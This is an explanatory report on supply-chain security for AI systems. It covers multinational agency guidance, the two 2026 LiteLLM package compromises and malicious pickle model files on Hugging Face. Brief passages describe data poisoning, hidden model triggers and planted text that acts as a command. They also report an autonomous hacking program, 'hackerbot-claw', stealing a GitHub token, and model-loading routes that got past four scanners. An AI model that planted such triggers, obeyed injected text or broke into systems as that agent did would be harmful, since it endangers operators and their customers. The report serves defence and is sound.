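# Supply-chain risk management for AI systems in critical infrastructure and enterprise deployments

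## What an AI supply chain is and how its risks are managed

An AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services used to build and run an AI system. Most organisations that deploy AI make only a small share of these themselves. A bank or a water company that wants a chatbot will usually rent a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text), connect it to its own records with free software that other people maintain, and run the result on a cloud provider's computers. Any of these suppliers can make a mistake, suffer a break-in or withdraw a product, and the customer bears some of the consequences. Supply-chain risk management means knowing what the parts are and who supplies them, choosing and checking suppliers, confirming that what arrives is what the supplier sent, and limiting the damage when a supplier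 fails.

Security agencies already had advice of this kind for ordinary software and equipment. In October 2025, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), published a version for AI. The March 2026 revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), also carries the names of agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its additions include sections on testing outside data before use and testing model performance.

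The eight-country guidance is advisory. The agencies leave each organisation to prioritise measures based on its own risk assessment, and a disclaimer describes the material as general. The guidance builds on the Australian Signals Directorate's more general *Cyber supply chain risk management*. According to that document, however, a 2018 law lets the Australian government issue binding directions to critical infrastructure providers when it sees a national security concern in a supplier.

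### One assistant and its six parts

Suppose a water utility puts an AI assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about bills and burst pipes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes a typical arrangement for such a system. One program filters the question for abuse and private details. Another searches the utility's documents for relevant passages by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text and are stored in a "vector database". The application then sends the question and passages to the model and filters the answer before returning it to the customer. Organizations other than the utility often make these components.

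The assistant's data includes the old support conversations that the utility used to adapt the model, and the help pages and price lists that it searches. This data can cause failures even without an attacker. For example, conversations from before a price change will teach the model wrong answers. The eight agencies also warn of data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to make the model perform worse or react in a chosen way to a particular feature of the input. A sentence planted in a help page can also work as a command, because a model may treat text that it reads as an instruction. Customers' names or addresses may leak too, since a persistent questioner can sometimes extract training data from a model.

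The utility may download a model or rent access to one, and the risks differ. A downloaded model file can contain malicious code that runs when somebody opens it, or a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. With a rented model, the utility never handles the file, and the provider can change the model without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that this is awkward for a customer that has tuned its prompts, filters and test thresholds to one model's behaviour. The customer can restore an earlier version of its own parts, but not a model that the provider no longer serves. They cite a benchmark on which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

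Software means everything that connects these pieces. Programmers rarely write all of it themselves. They build on dependencies, which are pieces of outside software that a program needs to run, and most dependencies have dependencies of their own. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an attack in late 2022 that required no knowledge of AI. It involved PyTorch, a free framework for building and running models. PyTorch's developers kept a component named torchtriton in their own index of test releases. An attacker uploaded a different package under the same name to the Python Package Index, the main public store of Python code. The standard installer gave the public store priority, so people who installed a test release of PyTorch received the attacker's package, which collected usernames, system settings and personal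 files and sent them out.

Infrastructure is the layer of cloud machines, storage and networks on which the assistant runs. The eight agencies regard most of its risks as those of any computer system. A few relate more closely to AI. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI notes that a vector database serving several companies may leak one company's documents to another. Hardware is chiefly the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. Their drivers and built-in control software give attackers more places to hide, so the agencies advise owners to accept only signed drivers and to have machines check their own start-up software. A utility that rents its processors by the hour can do neither and has to rely on its cloud provider's promises.

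Third-party services cover anything other companies run for the utility, which can include the whole assistant. Those companies have their own suppliers, called fourth parties, with whom the utility has no contract. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes a breach at one such supplier, Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to the website where business customers manage their access to its models. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an intruder had copied part of its data. OpenAI received the affected dataset on November 25 and announced the breach the next day. The dataset held names, email addresses and rough locations of some of those customers, but no conversations, passwords or access keys. If a utility rented its model from OpenAI, the intruder could have obtained its developers' details and used them to write a convincing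 fake message from OpenAI, even if the utility had never heard of Mixpanel.

### The management cycle

The agencies group their recommendations by topic and do not number them. The recommendations form eight steps when arranged in the order an organisation would carry them out. The organisation repeats these steps as its systems and suppliers change.

The agencies want organisations to start by identifying their suppliers and subcontractors and demanding a software bill of materials, or SBOM, for what they buy. CISA (2025), the US government's cyber security agency, defines an SBOM as a formal record of the components in a piece of software and the relations between them, and compares it to a list of ingredients. When an organisation learns that a package is dangerous, it can check its SBOMs to see whether it has that package instead of having to search for it. The agencies also ask for an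 AI bill of materials, which adds models and datasets.

Few organisations seem to have a complete list of this kind. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) report that 78% of workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. The report's survey had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so the figure represents about 14 people and is only weak evidence.

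One reason is the large number of parts. Cesarano and Monperrus counted them for a complete set of open-source AI software, from data collection to the delivery of answers. They used a language model to help find candidate projects for each job in such a system, and kept only the 48 whose use in real operations they could confirm from a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog. Those 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing the full chain of dependencies leads to 11,508 packages. The code runs to about 392 million lines, with 82.6 million in the chosen projects and nearly four times as many, 309 million, in the packages they pull in.

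A utility that rents its model would run only a fraction of this code, since the 48 projects include tools for training models. But the count also leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, and anything a program calls only at runtime, such as a GPU driver. Lines of code don't measure risk directly, so the count is best read as a sign of how much code an operator trusts without having looked at it.

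Since nobody can examine 11,508 packages with equal care, the next step is to rank suppliers by the harm they could do. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that a complete list may not be achievable and puts first those suppliers whose products perform security functions, have privileged access, handle sensitive data or sit in sensitive places. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber supply chain*, which the eight agencies refer to, grades each product's sensitivity as low, medium or high and bases the effort put into examining the supplier on that grade. By that test, the utility's model provider and cloud host rank near the top, because customers' conversations pass through both. Software libraries are harder to rank, because even a trivial one usually runs with the same access as the program that loads it. A small package from an unknown author can therefore do as much damage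 as a large one.

The next step is vetting, which means assessing a supplier before signing a contract and again during it. The eight agencies advise buyers to examine the supplier's security, its handling of data and its own supply chain. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds ownership to that list, especially whether a foreign government could compel the company to act against the customer's country.

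The buyer then uses what it has learned to set the contract terms. The agencies suggest terms that forbid the supplier to train models on the customer's data, specify where the data may be stored, grant a right to audit, require continuity of service and assign responsibility for each part of security. They also want suppliers to report incidents as soon as they discover them. The Mixpanel case shows that this duty should also cover the supplier's own suppliers, because the utility could enforce a reporting deadline on OpenAI, but only OpenAI could enforce one on Mixpanel. However, the Australian Signals Directorate warns against excessively restrictive demands on suppliers that have no part in highly sensitive systems.

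When a file arrives, the customer verifies it. The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. One common method produces a 64-character hash whatever the file's size, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash. The supplier publishes the hash, and the customer computes it again from the received copy. If the two differ, something changed on the way. However, an intruder who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature helps because the supplier signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file.

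The eight agencies acknowledge that these checks can't detect changes made to a file before it was published. A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as the one at its source. If an attacker has already tampered with a dataset on the supplier's computers, the utility will receive the tampered version with a matching hash and probably a valid signature.

Outsiders can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes, since a mismatch exposes anything that slipped in during the original build. The agencies recommend such reproducible builds for models as well, but Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the method covers only part of how a model is made. Two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because small differences in the order of calculations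 build up over millions of steps. A mismatch after retraining is therefore not evidence of tampering. Outsiders can still repeat and check the data preparation and the packaging of the finished weights, but they have to rely on someone else's account of the training itself.

The agencies therefore advise keeping outside data on separate machines, scanning it there for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moving it inside only once it has passed. They want organisations to test models before first use and at intervals afterwards, and to keep a register of the exact versions that have passed. They also warn that the test's comparison is worthless if someone has also tampered with the reference data.

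Once the assistant is live, the next task is to monitor it. Conventional software with a faulty part tends to stop or report an error. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a faulty AI system often keeps giving plausible answers of lower quality, while the usual dashboards, which track speed and error rates, show no problem. They propose labelling every answer with the versions of the model, prompt, document index and filters that produced it, and watching for statistical shifts in the answers. They judge that mainstream software for running models does neither. The agencies ask for more modest monitoring, which checks inputs and outputs for unusual behaviour, as well as continuing checks on suppliers and timely security updates.

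For the last step, response, the agencies ask for an incident response plan for the AI supply chain but don't specify its contents. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services, notified the people affected, ended the relationship and began wider reviews of its other suppliers. The utility's plan would similarly need to cover how to cut off each supplier, which approved version to go back to, which passwords and keys to replace, and how to answer customers while the assistant is down.

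### The claim to be tested

Nearly all of this would be sensible for any software purchase, which is why we ask how much it achieves. The cases of 2025 and 2026 can test the claim that ordinary supplier controls stop more real harm than defences against sophisticated attacks do. That claim depends on which of two meanings "sophisticated" has.

Some attacks on AI models use mathematically crafted inputs. In an example that Smith and Ingram reproduce, researchers made calculated changes to a photograph of a school bus, too slight for a person to notice, and an image classifier then labelled it an ostrich. An attacker with full access to a model can compute how each part of the input affects the model's error, then change the input to increase that error. Defences include training the model on such altered inputs. Smith and Ingram hold that if attackers already have access to a system, conventional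 cyber attacks on its AI part are often more practical than mathematical ones. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) supports a limited form of this claim. Sherman thinks that existing practices such as access controls, monitoring and encryption could handle many of the risks to AI data, but that poisoned training data and backdoors hidden in a model need their own protections. The claim is best read as being about which defences prevent more harm overall, and it allows that some attacks will get past every ordinary control.

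The other meaning concerns the attacker. Elite intruders are well-funded teams, often working for a state, that can find unknown flaws, place their own people inside a company or tamper with equipment before delivery. Defences against them, such as networks with no outside connection, guarded buildings and close inspection of hardware, are expensive. On this reading, an organisation with a limited budget prevents more harm by knowing its suppliers, limiting their access and checking what they deliver than by preparing for elite intruders.

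A single case can be evidence about one reading and not the other. If a state's hackers got in with a supplier's stolen password, the case would suggest that ordinary controls can matter even against elite intruders, but it would provide no evidence about doctored photographs. Measurement is also difficult for both readings, because a break-in leaves victims and an investigation, while an attack that a control stopped often leaves no public trace.

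## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is a free program that passes requests from an organisation's software to the companies that sell access to AI models. In March 2026, and again in October, attackers published versions of it that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. Both break-ins are unusually well documented in public, partly because LiteLLM's makers wrote up their own mistakes.

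### A gateway full of keys

Engineers call a program of this kind a gateway. Each AI provider has its own request format and gives every customer an access key, a secret string that identifies who will pay. A company's applications send all their requests to the gateway in one format, and the gateway translates each request, attaches the right key and forwards it to the chosen provider. If the water utility's usual model stopped responding, a gateway could send customers' questions to another company's model. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, LiteLLM also controls which employees may use which functions, tracks what they spend, and has 97 million downloads a month.

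A gateway needs the keys to every provider it serves, so an attacker who takes over the gateway gets them all. It often runs on a machine that also holds passwords for databases and cloud accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to prioritise suppliers with privileged access and sensitive data. LiteLLM would rank near the top by that standard, but many organisations would not have known to list it. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by a security company, names several popular AI development toolkits that can install LiteLLM as a dependency, including CrewAI, DSPy and MLflow.

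### March: in through the security scanner

The March attack started with another free tool, Trivy, which checks software for known security flaws. SOCRadar traces the attack to late February, when an autonomous hacking program named hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow on GitHub, the website where Trivy's developers keep their code. It stole an access token, a long password that one program uses to identify itself to another. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials on March 1, but not all at once, so the intruder may have seen some of the replacements.

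On March 19, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the surviving access. It worked through a service account called aqua-bot, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group pointed nearly all the version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, and four minutes later it published a malicious release of Trivy itself.

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy inside its release pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests and publishes a program. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three weaknesses that let a compromised scanner steal passwords. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. The passwords for publishing new versions were stored in that environment as fixed values, which stayed valid until somebody changed them. The pipeline did not restrict Trivy to a known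 version. The scanner could therefore read passwords it did not need, including the token for the Python Package Index (PyPI).

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and 1.82.8 13 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes early evidence that they bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly. The source code on GitHub was unchanged, so a customer who read it would have found nothing wrong.

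Version 1.82.8 was more dangerous than 1.82.7. According to FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?*, the malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a type of file that Python reads every time it starts, so the theft began when any Python program ran on the machine, including the installer. The malware gathered cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers, then encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address unrelated to the company.

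The attackers had made a programming error. Their file launched a second copy of Python, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until one developer's computer stopped working (InfoQ, 2026). FutureSearch, a company that runs AI research agents, was the first to alert PyPI and posted updates through the day in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

### How many installations?

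PyPI's *Incident Report* gives the most direct figures, because PyPI runs the package index. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and took another 1 hour 12 minutes to quarantine the releases, which blocks further installation. The malicious versions were exposed for 2 hours 32 minutes in total, and people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times in that period.

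PyPI used these numbers to estimate what share of users accept whatever version is newest. During the 152-minute exposure, the malicious versions had about 780 installations a minute. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. Dividing 780 by a mid-range figure of 1,700 gives 46%, and the ends of the range give roughly 50% and 40%. The malicious installations must all have been unpinned, meaning free to take a new release, since nobody had deliberately chosen a version that was a few minutes old.

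The estimate is rough because it compares a Tuesday, around midday in Europe, with an average that includes nights and weekends. If LiteLLM gets more downloads than average at that hour, the true share was lower. Each download also can't be counted as a separate victim, because automated systems often fetch a fresh copy each time they build a program, and one company may account for hundreds of downloads.

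*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports a smaller count of 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, which Daniel Hnyk made from PyPI's public download data. LiteLLM's own notice also gives a shorter exposure, of "about 40 minutes". Hnyk's shorter window accounts for most of the difference between his count and PyPI's total. His count averages about 1,000 downloads a minute, and the later 106 minutes would need only about 680 a minute to reach that total.

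PyPI's longer window is more credible than the 46-minute one, which would have ended at 11:25 if counted from 10:39. PyPI's timings put the first report at about 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. An operator that searched its records for only the first 40 minutes would have missed nearly three quarters of the exposure period. LiteLLM took the safer course of advising customers to treat anything installed up to 16:00 as suspect.

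### What pinning, lock files and cooldowns would have done

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version. Systems pinned to LiteLLM 1.82.6 would have received that version on March 24, whatever else was on PyPI. Giskard (2026) reports that some of its services used LiteLLM, but that its commercial customers were unaffected because it had pinned a clean version. LiteLLM customers who ran the official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were also unaffected because the company behind LiteLLM had pinned the image's contents.

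But an organisation can't pin a package that it doesn't know it has. FutureSearch examined the version requirements that 2,337 packages depending directly on LiteLLM had at the time of the attack. Of these, 1,671 set no limit on the version, only 283 had limits that excluded the malicious releases, and the other 383 presumably had limits that were too loose. So 88% of the packages could have installed the malware, and a developer who had pinned one of them could still have received the newest LiteLLM with it.

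A lock file deals with this problem. It lists the exact version of every package in a program, including the dependencies of dependencies, with a hash of each file. The installer then refuses any file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" does not produce a real lock file, because it records versions without hashes. FutureSearch points out that a lock file protects the organisation that builds with it, but not people who install a library from that organisation, because they get the library's loose requirements and not its lock file.

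Hashes would have added little protection against the malicious LiteLLM releases, because these had new version numbers and a complete list of old version numbers was enough to keep them out. Hashes would have helped a great deal at Trivy, where the attackers moved existing labels onto malicious code. A project that had pinned the add-on to a trusted label would have received the malware, unless it had pinned the hash of the code instead. PyPI recommends hashes over labels for this reason.

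Pinning and lock files don't protect developers while they are updating dependencies. A developer who refreshed a lock file at noon on March 24 could have locked in the malware along with a matching hash. A dependency cooldown reduces this risk by refusing any release younger than a set age, and PyPI uses three days as its example. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases after two and a half hours, and Telnyx, another package poisoned in the same campaign, after 3 hours 42 minutes. A three-day wait is about 19 times as long as the slower of the two. Setting up a cooldown takes one line in the settings of uv, a popular installer. PyPI announced the same option for pip, Python's standard installer, from April 2026.

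### The cost of waiting

The main objection to cooldowns is that somebody has to install a malicious release before anybody notices it, so if everyone waited three days, the malware would be discovered on the fourth. The March compromise supports this objection. The discovery began with a crash on the machine of someone who had installed the release, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, cited by InfoQ, thought the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the attackers' error. The 13 reports PyPI received came from worried users.

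The October attack suggests the opposite. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported that release 27 minutes after it appeared, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). PyPI also works with outside researchers who regularly scan packages for malware, and reports from a trusted group of them can trigger a quarantine automatically, as happened with Telnyx. These researchers have a professional reason to check packages early, and they can do so on isolated machines. Many less careful users also install new releases early, if anything near 40% of installations still take the newest version. An operator of a power grid or a hospital loses little by letting others install first. A cooldown works best against attackers who act quickly, because it can't stop malware that stays dormant for longer than the wait.

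Delaying upgrades can also cause problems. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) describes how the company became cautious about upgrading LiteLLM after March and fell into the habit of staying a release or two behind. On June 4 it moved to a version that silently removed the labels the company used to match each AI request to a customer. Its billing system found no costs to charge, so it charged nobody for six and a half days. The company had collected about $1,189 the day before the upgrade. LiteLLM's developers had removed the feature responsible on May 12, but not from the older release line that FutureSearch chose.

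FutureSearch blames several things for this, including its own alarms, which were set to trigger when spending rose too fast but not when it fell to zero. A three-day cooldown would not have caused the problem, because the fix was three weeks old. The case is evidence against routinely running old versions, which is a different policy from a short cooldown.

Leaving a dependency pinned to an old version also creates a security risk. In March, LiteLLM told affected users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once it had verified one. At the end of April, the company announced a flaw in its gateway's access-key check that let an attacker insert database commands into a request. LiteLLM lists the affected versions as 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a customer who had followed the March advice by pinning 1.82.6 and had not updated since was running a vulnerable gateway.

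PyPI therefore recommends pairing a cooldown with a scanner for known flaws, so that urgent fixes are installed without delay. Two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, make that exception by default. But the exception only works if somebody has labelled the release as a security fix, and LiteLLM released its April fix before it published the warning. A supplier has some reason to delay a warning. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can use a public fix to work out an attack before customers have upgraded. The company opened a service on November 12 that gives organisations the most serious fixes privately before publishing them. For customers outside that service, the first attack may come less than three days after a public fix, so a cooldown with no exceptions would be a mistake.

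### October: a key that nobody cancelled

On May 27, 2026, somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public folder on GitHub. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that the file contained the master key to an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and proposed it to the company's projects. Staff noticed the mistake quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

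The credential remained valid for 136 days. On October 10, an attacker whom nobody has publicly identified used it to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token there. The agents used this token to propose code changes, which requires few permissions. But the token belonged to the owner of the company's entire GitHub account, and nobody had restricted it. GitHub normally requires a second proof of identity before an owner can make a sensitive change, but not when the request uses this kind of token.

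That evening the attacker used the token to run jobs in the company's private projects, and those jobs collected the tokens of two senior engineers. The jobs took about a minute to start, according to The Hacker News, and the attacker deleted the job records shortly afterwards. The company noticed nothing for the next 11 days.

On October 21 the attacker set out to make the release pipeline fetch LiteLLM's source code from a copy the attacker controlled, at "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker first proposed the change in the normal way but could not get it approved, because BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, allowed very few people to approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and forced the change through.

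Publishing a release still took two people. Normally an engineer started it and a special account that worked only on one device in the company's office approved it. Earlier the same week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to ship fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another.

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and the Docker images followed seven minutes later. LiteLLM wrote in a follow-up post that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have exposed the malware. The company learned of the attack shortly before 13:00, nearly an hour after Upwind's researcher had reported it. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people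 with access to them.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported the company's first theory, that the tokens had leaked through an internal gateway's logs. Jensen and Wang's account replaced that theory two days after the attack.

### Why the repairs after March did not hold

*April Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after the March attack, giving each stage a separate environment so that a compromised scanner could no longer read publishing passwords. In its article *LiteLLM*, the German trade magazine IT-Administrator lists further changes, including signed images, an approval account tied to an office laptop, and a system called Trusted Publishers. LiteLLM had also announced an updated security audit report in September.

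Trusted Publishers replaces the long-lived publishing password with a short-lived credential, which the pipeline obtains for each release by proving its identity to PyPI. This would probably have blocked the March attack, or at least made it much harder. The attackers had poisoned Trivy on March 19 and did not upload the LiteLLM releases until March 24, so a short-lived credential stolen early in that period would have expired by then. But the system gives no protection when the attacker controls the pipeline itself. In October the pipeline requested a new credential from PyPI, as designed, and used it to publish the attacker's code.

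The repairs closed the route that the March attackers had used, but the October attacker came in through an experimental tool, which was outside the release pipeline but held a token with power over it. The relaxed approval rule was probably not decisive, despite its timing. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule, and they believe that the two engineers' identities served mainly to avoid suspicious log entries. It would have taken little effort to cancel the master key in May, which would have closed this route, or to limit the token to proposing code, which would have left the attacker with far less to work with.

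The March attack resulted from the same failure. Aqua Security knew an intruder had taken a credential, but it did not finish replacing its passwords. LiteLLM knew it had exposed a key and drew up a list, but did not finish it. Aqua had detected its problem nearly three weeks before the attackers exploited it, and LiteLLM had detected its own four and a half months before.

This supports the claim about ordinary controls if the claim concerns mathematically crafted attacks on models, since neither attacker needed to deceive or alter a model. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* calls the October attacker's way in "ordinary", and that seems right. The evidence is thinner if the claim concerns elite intruders. SOCRadar describes TeamPCP as a group that works for money, and because the October attacker is unidentified, nobody can say how that attacker would have fared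 against a better-defended supplier.

The controls that failed were also the supplier's. A customer can't cancel a supplier's leaked key and has no way of knowing that it exists. A customer can, however, wait before installing a new release, and that worked both times, since LiteLLM states that all versions before 1.107.0 were safe. In March the official Docker image was safe too, but in October the images labelled "latest" and "main-stable" delivered the malware for more than two and a half hours. A customer who had learned from March to rely on the official image would have received the malware if their systems fetched the image by either label in that time. Pinning the image by its hash would have prevented this.

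In November, LiteLLM also stopped keeping a permanent signing key that a thief could steal. It announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a version with long-term support. The schedule matters because LiteLLM had relaxed the approval rule in order to release more often.

### Who was harmed

The October malware searched for credentials for cloud services, code repositories and AI coding tools. It also tried to copy the provider keys stored in LiteLLM's own database. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, somebody was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could reach. Access to AI models costs money, so a stolen account is immediately useful even if it holds no interesting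 data.

By PyPI's method of calculation, roughly 20% of LiteLLM installations took the malicious release in October, compared with 40 to 50% in March. The October release was available on PyPI for 104 minutes and was downloaded 49,000 times, or about 470 times a minute. Socket, another security company, puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 23 million downloads a week, or about 2,300 a minute. The figures come from different companies and may not be comparable, but the drop would fit with more users having adopted pins or cooldowns after March.

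The best-known victim of the March attack is Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train AI models. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM and described itself as "one of the thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed the breach and posted samples, including workplace messages and videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor would not say whether the intruders had obtained customers' or contractors' data. Meta reportedly stopped all work with Mercor indefinitely. Mercor also worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, and LiteLLM was a fourth party to all three customers.

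Estimates of the total damage come mostly from companies that sell security services. In August, CloudSEK put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. Hudson Rock linked a stolen 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. These are counts of organisations whose files appear in stolen data, and they do not show that anybody used a credential against each one.

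The records also show less about LiteLLM than the headlines suggested. SOCRadar, another security vendor, examined 2,188 of them individually and found that 2,085 of the organisations, or 95%, first appeared before March 24, and so before the malicious LiteLLM releases existed. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. Most of these organisations therefore seem to have lost their secrets through Trivy. Only 103 first appeared on March 24 or later, although that number may be low because the data contains less of what the LiteLLM malware collected.

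SOCRadar matches files to two critical infrastructure operators, the Finnish energy company Fortum, with 823 exposed secrets, and the German railway Deutsche Bahn, with 25, and it presents both as potential exposure. The evidence is stronger for the European Commission. CERT-EU, the European Union's cyber security team, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy stage of the campaign to enter a Commission cloud account, from which about 92 gigabytes of compressed data was taken.

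The danger continued after the malicious package was removed, because a stolen key works until its owner replaces it. In its August analysis, SOCRadar reported that a broker on Telegram was offering to sell more than 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign.

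## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Opening some AI model files runs code, so they can carry malware as the malicious LiteLLM releases did, even though a model looks more like data than software. The largest public source of models is Hugging Face, a website (or "hub") where anyone can publish or download one. It hosts more than two million models, so an organisation that would rather run its own model than rent one is likely to start there.

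### What a model file contains

A model file mostly holds weights, the numbers that training produced. It must also describe how those numbers fit together, and some formats save other parts of the program that made the model.

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects from a running program. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), PyTorch made pickle the standard for saving models in 2018 because it is compact and can restore very complicated objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these instructions fetch a function by name and others call it. A benign file might call a function that reads weights into memory, but a malicious one can call the function that passes commands to the operating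 system. Those commands run with the permissions of whoever opened the file, and they can run before the model has processed any input.

Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a text header followed by raw numbers. The loading program only reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function that an attacker could misuse. GGUF, a format popular for language models, similarly separates description from data.

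New models have largely moved to the safer formats. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories (models' folders on the hub) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two teams counted differently, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the change. Publishers of the remaining pickle files include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular has 7.2 million downloads a month.

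### One download and the places to check it

Suppose an analyst at the water utility wants a small model that sorts customers' emails by mood. The publisher has uploaded the model file to Hugging Face, where scanners examine it and the site shows the results. This scan is the first check, and the utility does not control it.

The analyst then chooses a model and copies its name into a short program. At this point, the utility could require staff to use only safetensors or GGUF files. When the program runs, it requests the model from the hub by name and receives the newest version unless it specifies an exact one. The utility's network could block that request and send the analyst to an internal registry of models that somebody has already examined and approved.

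Once the file is on the laptop, the analyst can run a second scanner and compare the file's hash, though the hash only catches changes made in transit. When the program opens the file, PyTorch's restricted loader can let a pickle file call only a short list of approved functions. This is the last check that can stop hidden code from starting. Once the code is running, the utility can only limit what it reaches. It would reach little on a separate machine with no passwords or internet connection, but an analyst's laptop probably has both.

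### From a hundred malicious models to the present

In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that used pickle to run code. Smith and Ingram note that others were still turning up a year later. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined 13,466 files in formats that can run code and found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of them, mainly because it checked for pickle but not other risky formats.

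The best recent count of malicious models comes from Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. Their tool, ModelShield, opens and runs each model on an isolated machine and records the system calls it makes. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. By August 19 they had scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models and found 105 more malicious ones.

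About one model in every 2,300 was malicious. Most of these were probably demonstrations or tests, since Ali and Case describe only four of the 146 as real-world malware, or roughly one in 82,000 uploads. One of the four was disguised as a language model that should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10 kilobytes. It gave the attacker remote control of any computer that opened it, and people or automated systems downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield found it. Another already had 126 downloads when ModelShield found it, within an hour of its upload.

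These numbers are small compared with the 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in March. A stranger's new model has to attract users, whereas the LiteLLM attackers took over a package that organisations were already installing automatically. On this evidence, a random upload is a real but modest danger, and a malicious replacement for a model that people already trust would be much more dangerous.

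### What scanners catch and miss

Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and check the functions it names against a list. Some lists contain functions known to be dangerous, so the scanner misses any dangerous function not on the list. Others contain functions known to be safe, so the scanner also flags harmless models that use unlisted functions.

In a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Liu and colleagues measured how far an attacker could exploit these weaknesses. They searched the code of common AI libraries for every route by which opening a model file leads to opening a pickle, and found 22 in five libraries. They then made test files with an obviously malicious command at the end of each route and ran four scanners on them. Two were the free tools PickleScan and ModelScan, and two were services that Hugging Face applies to uploads, one its own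 and one from the security company Protect AI. All four missed 19 of the 22 routes.

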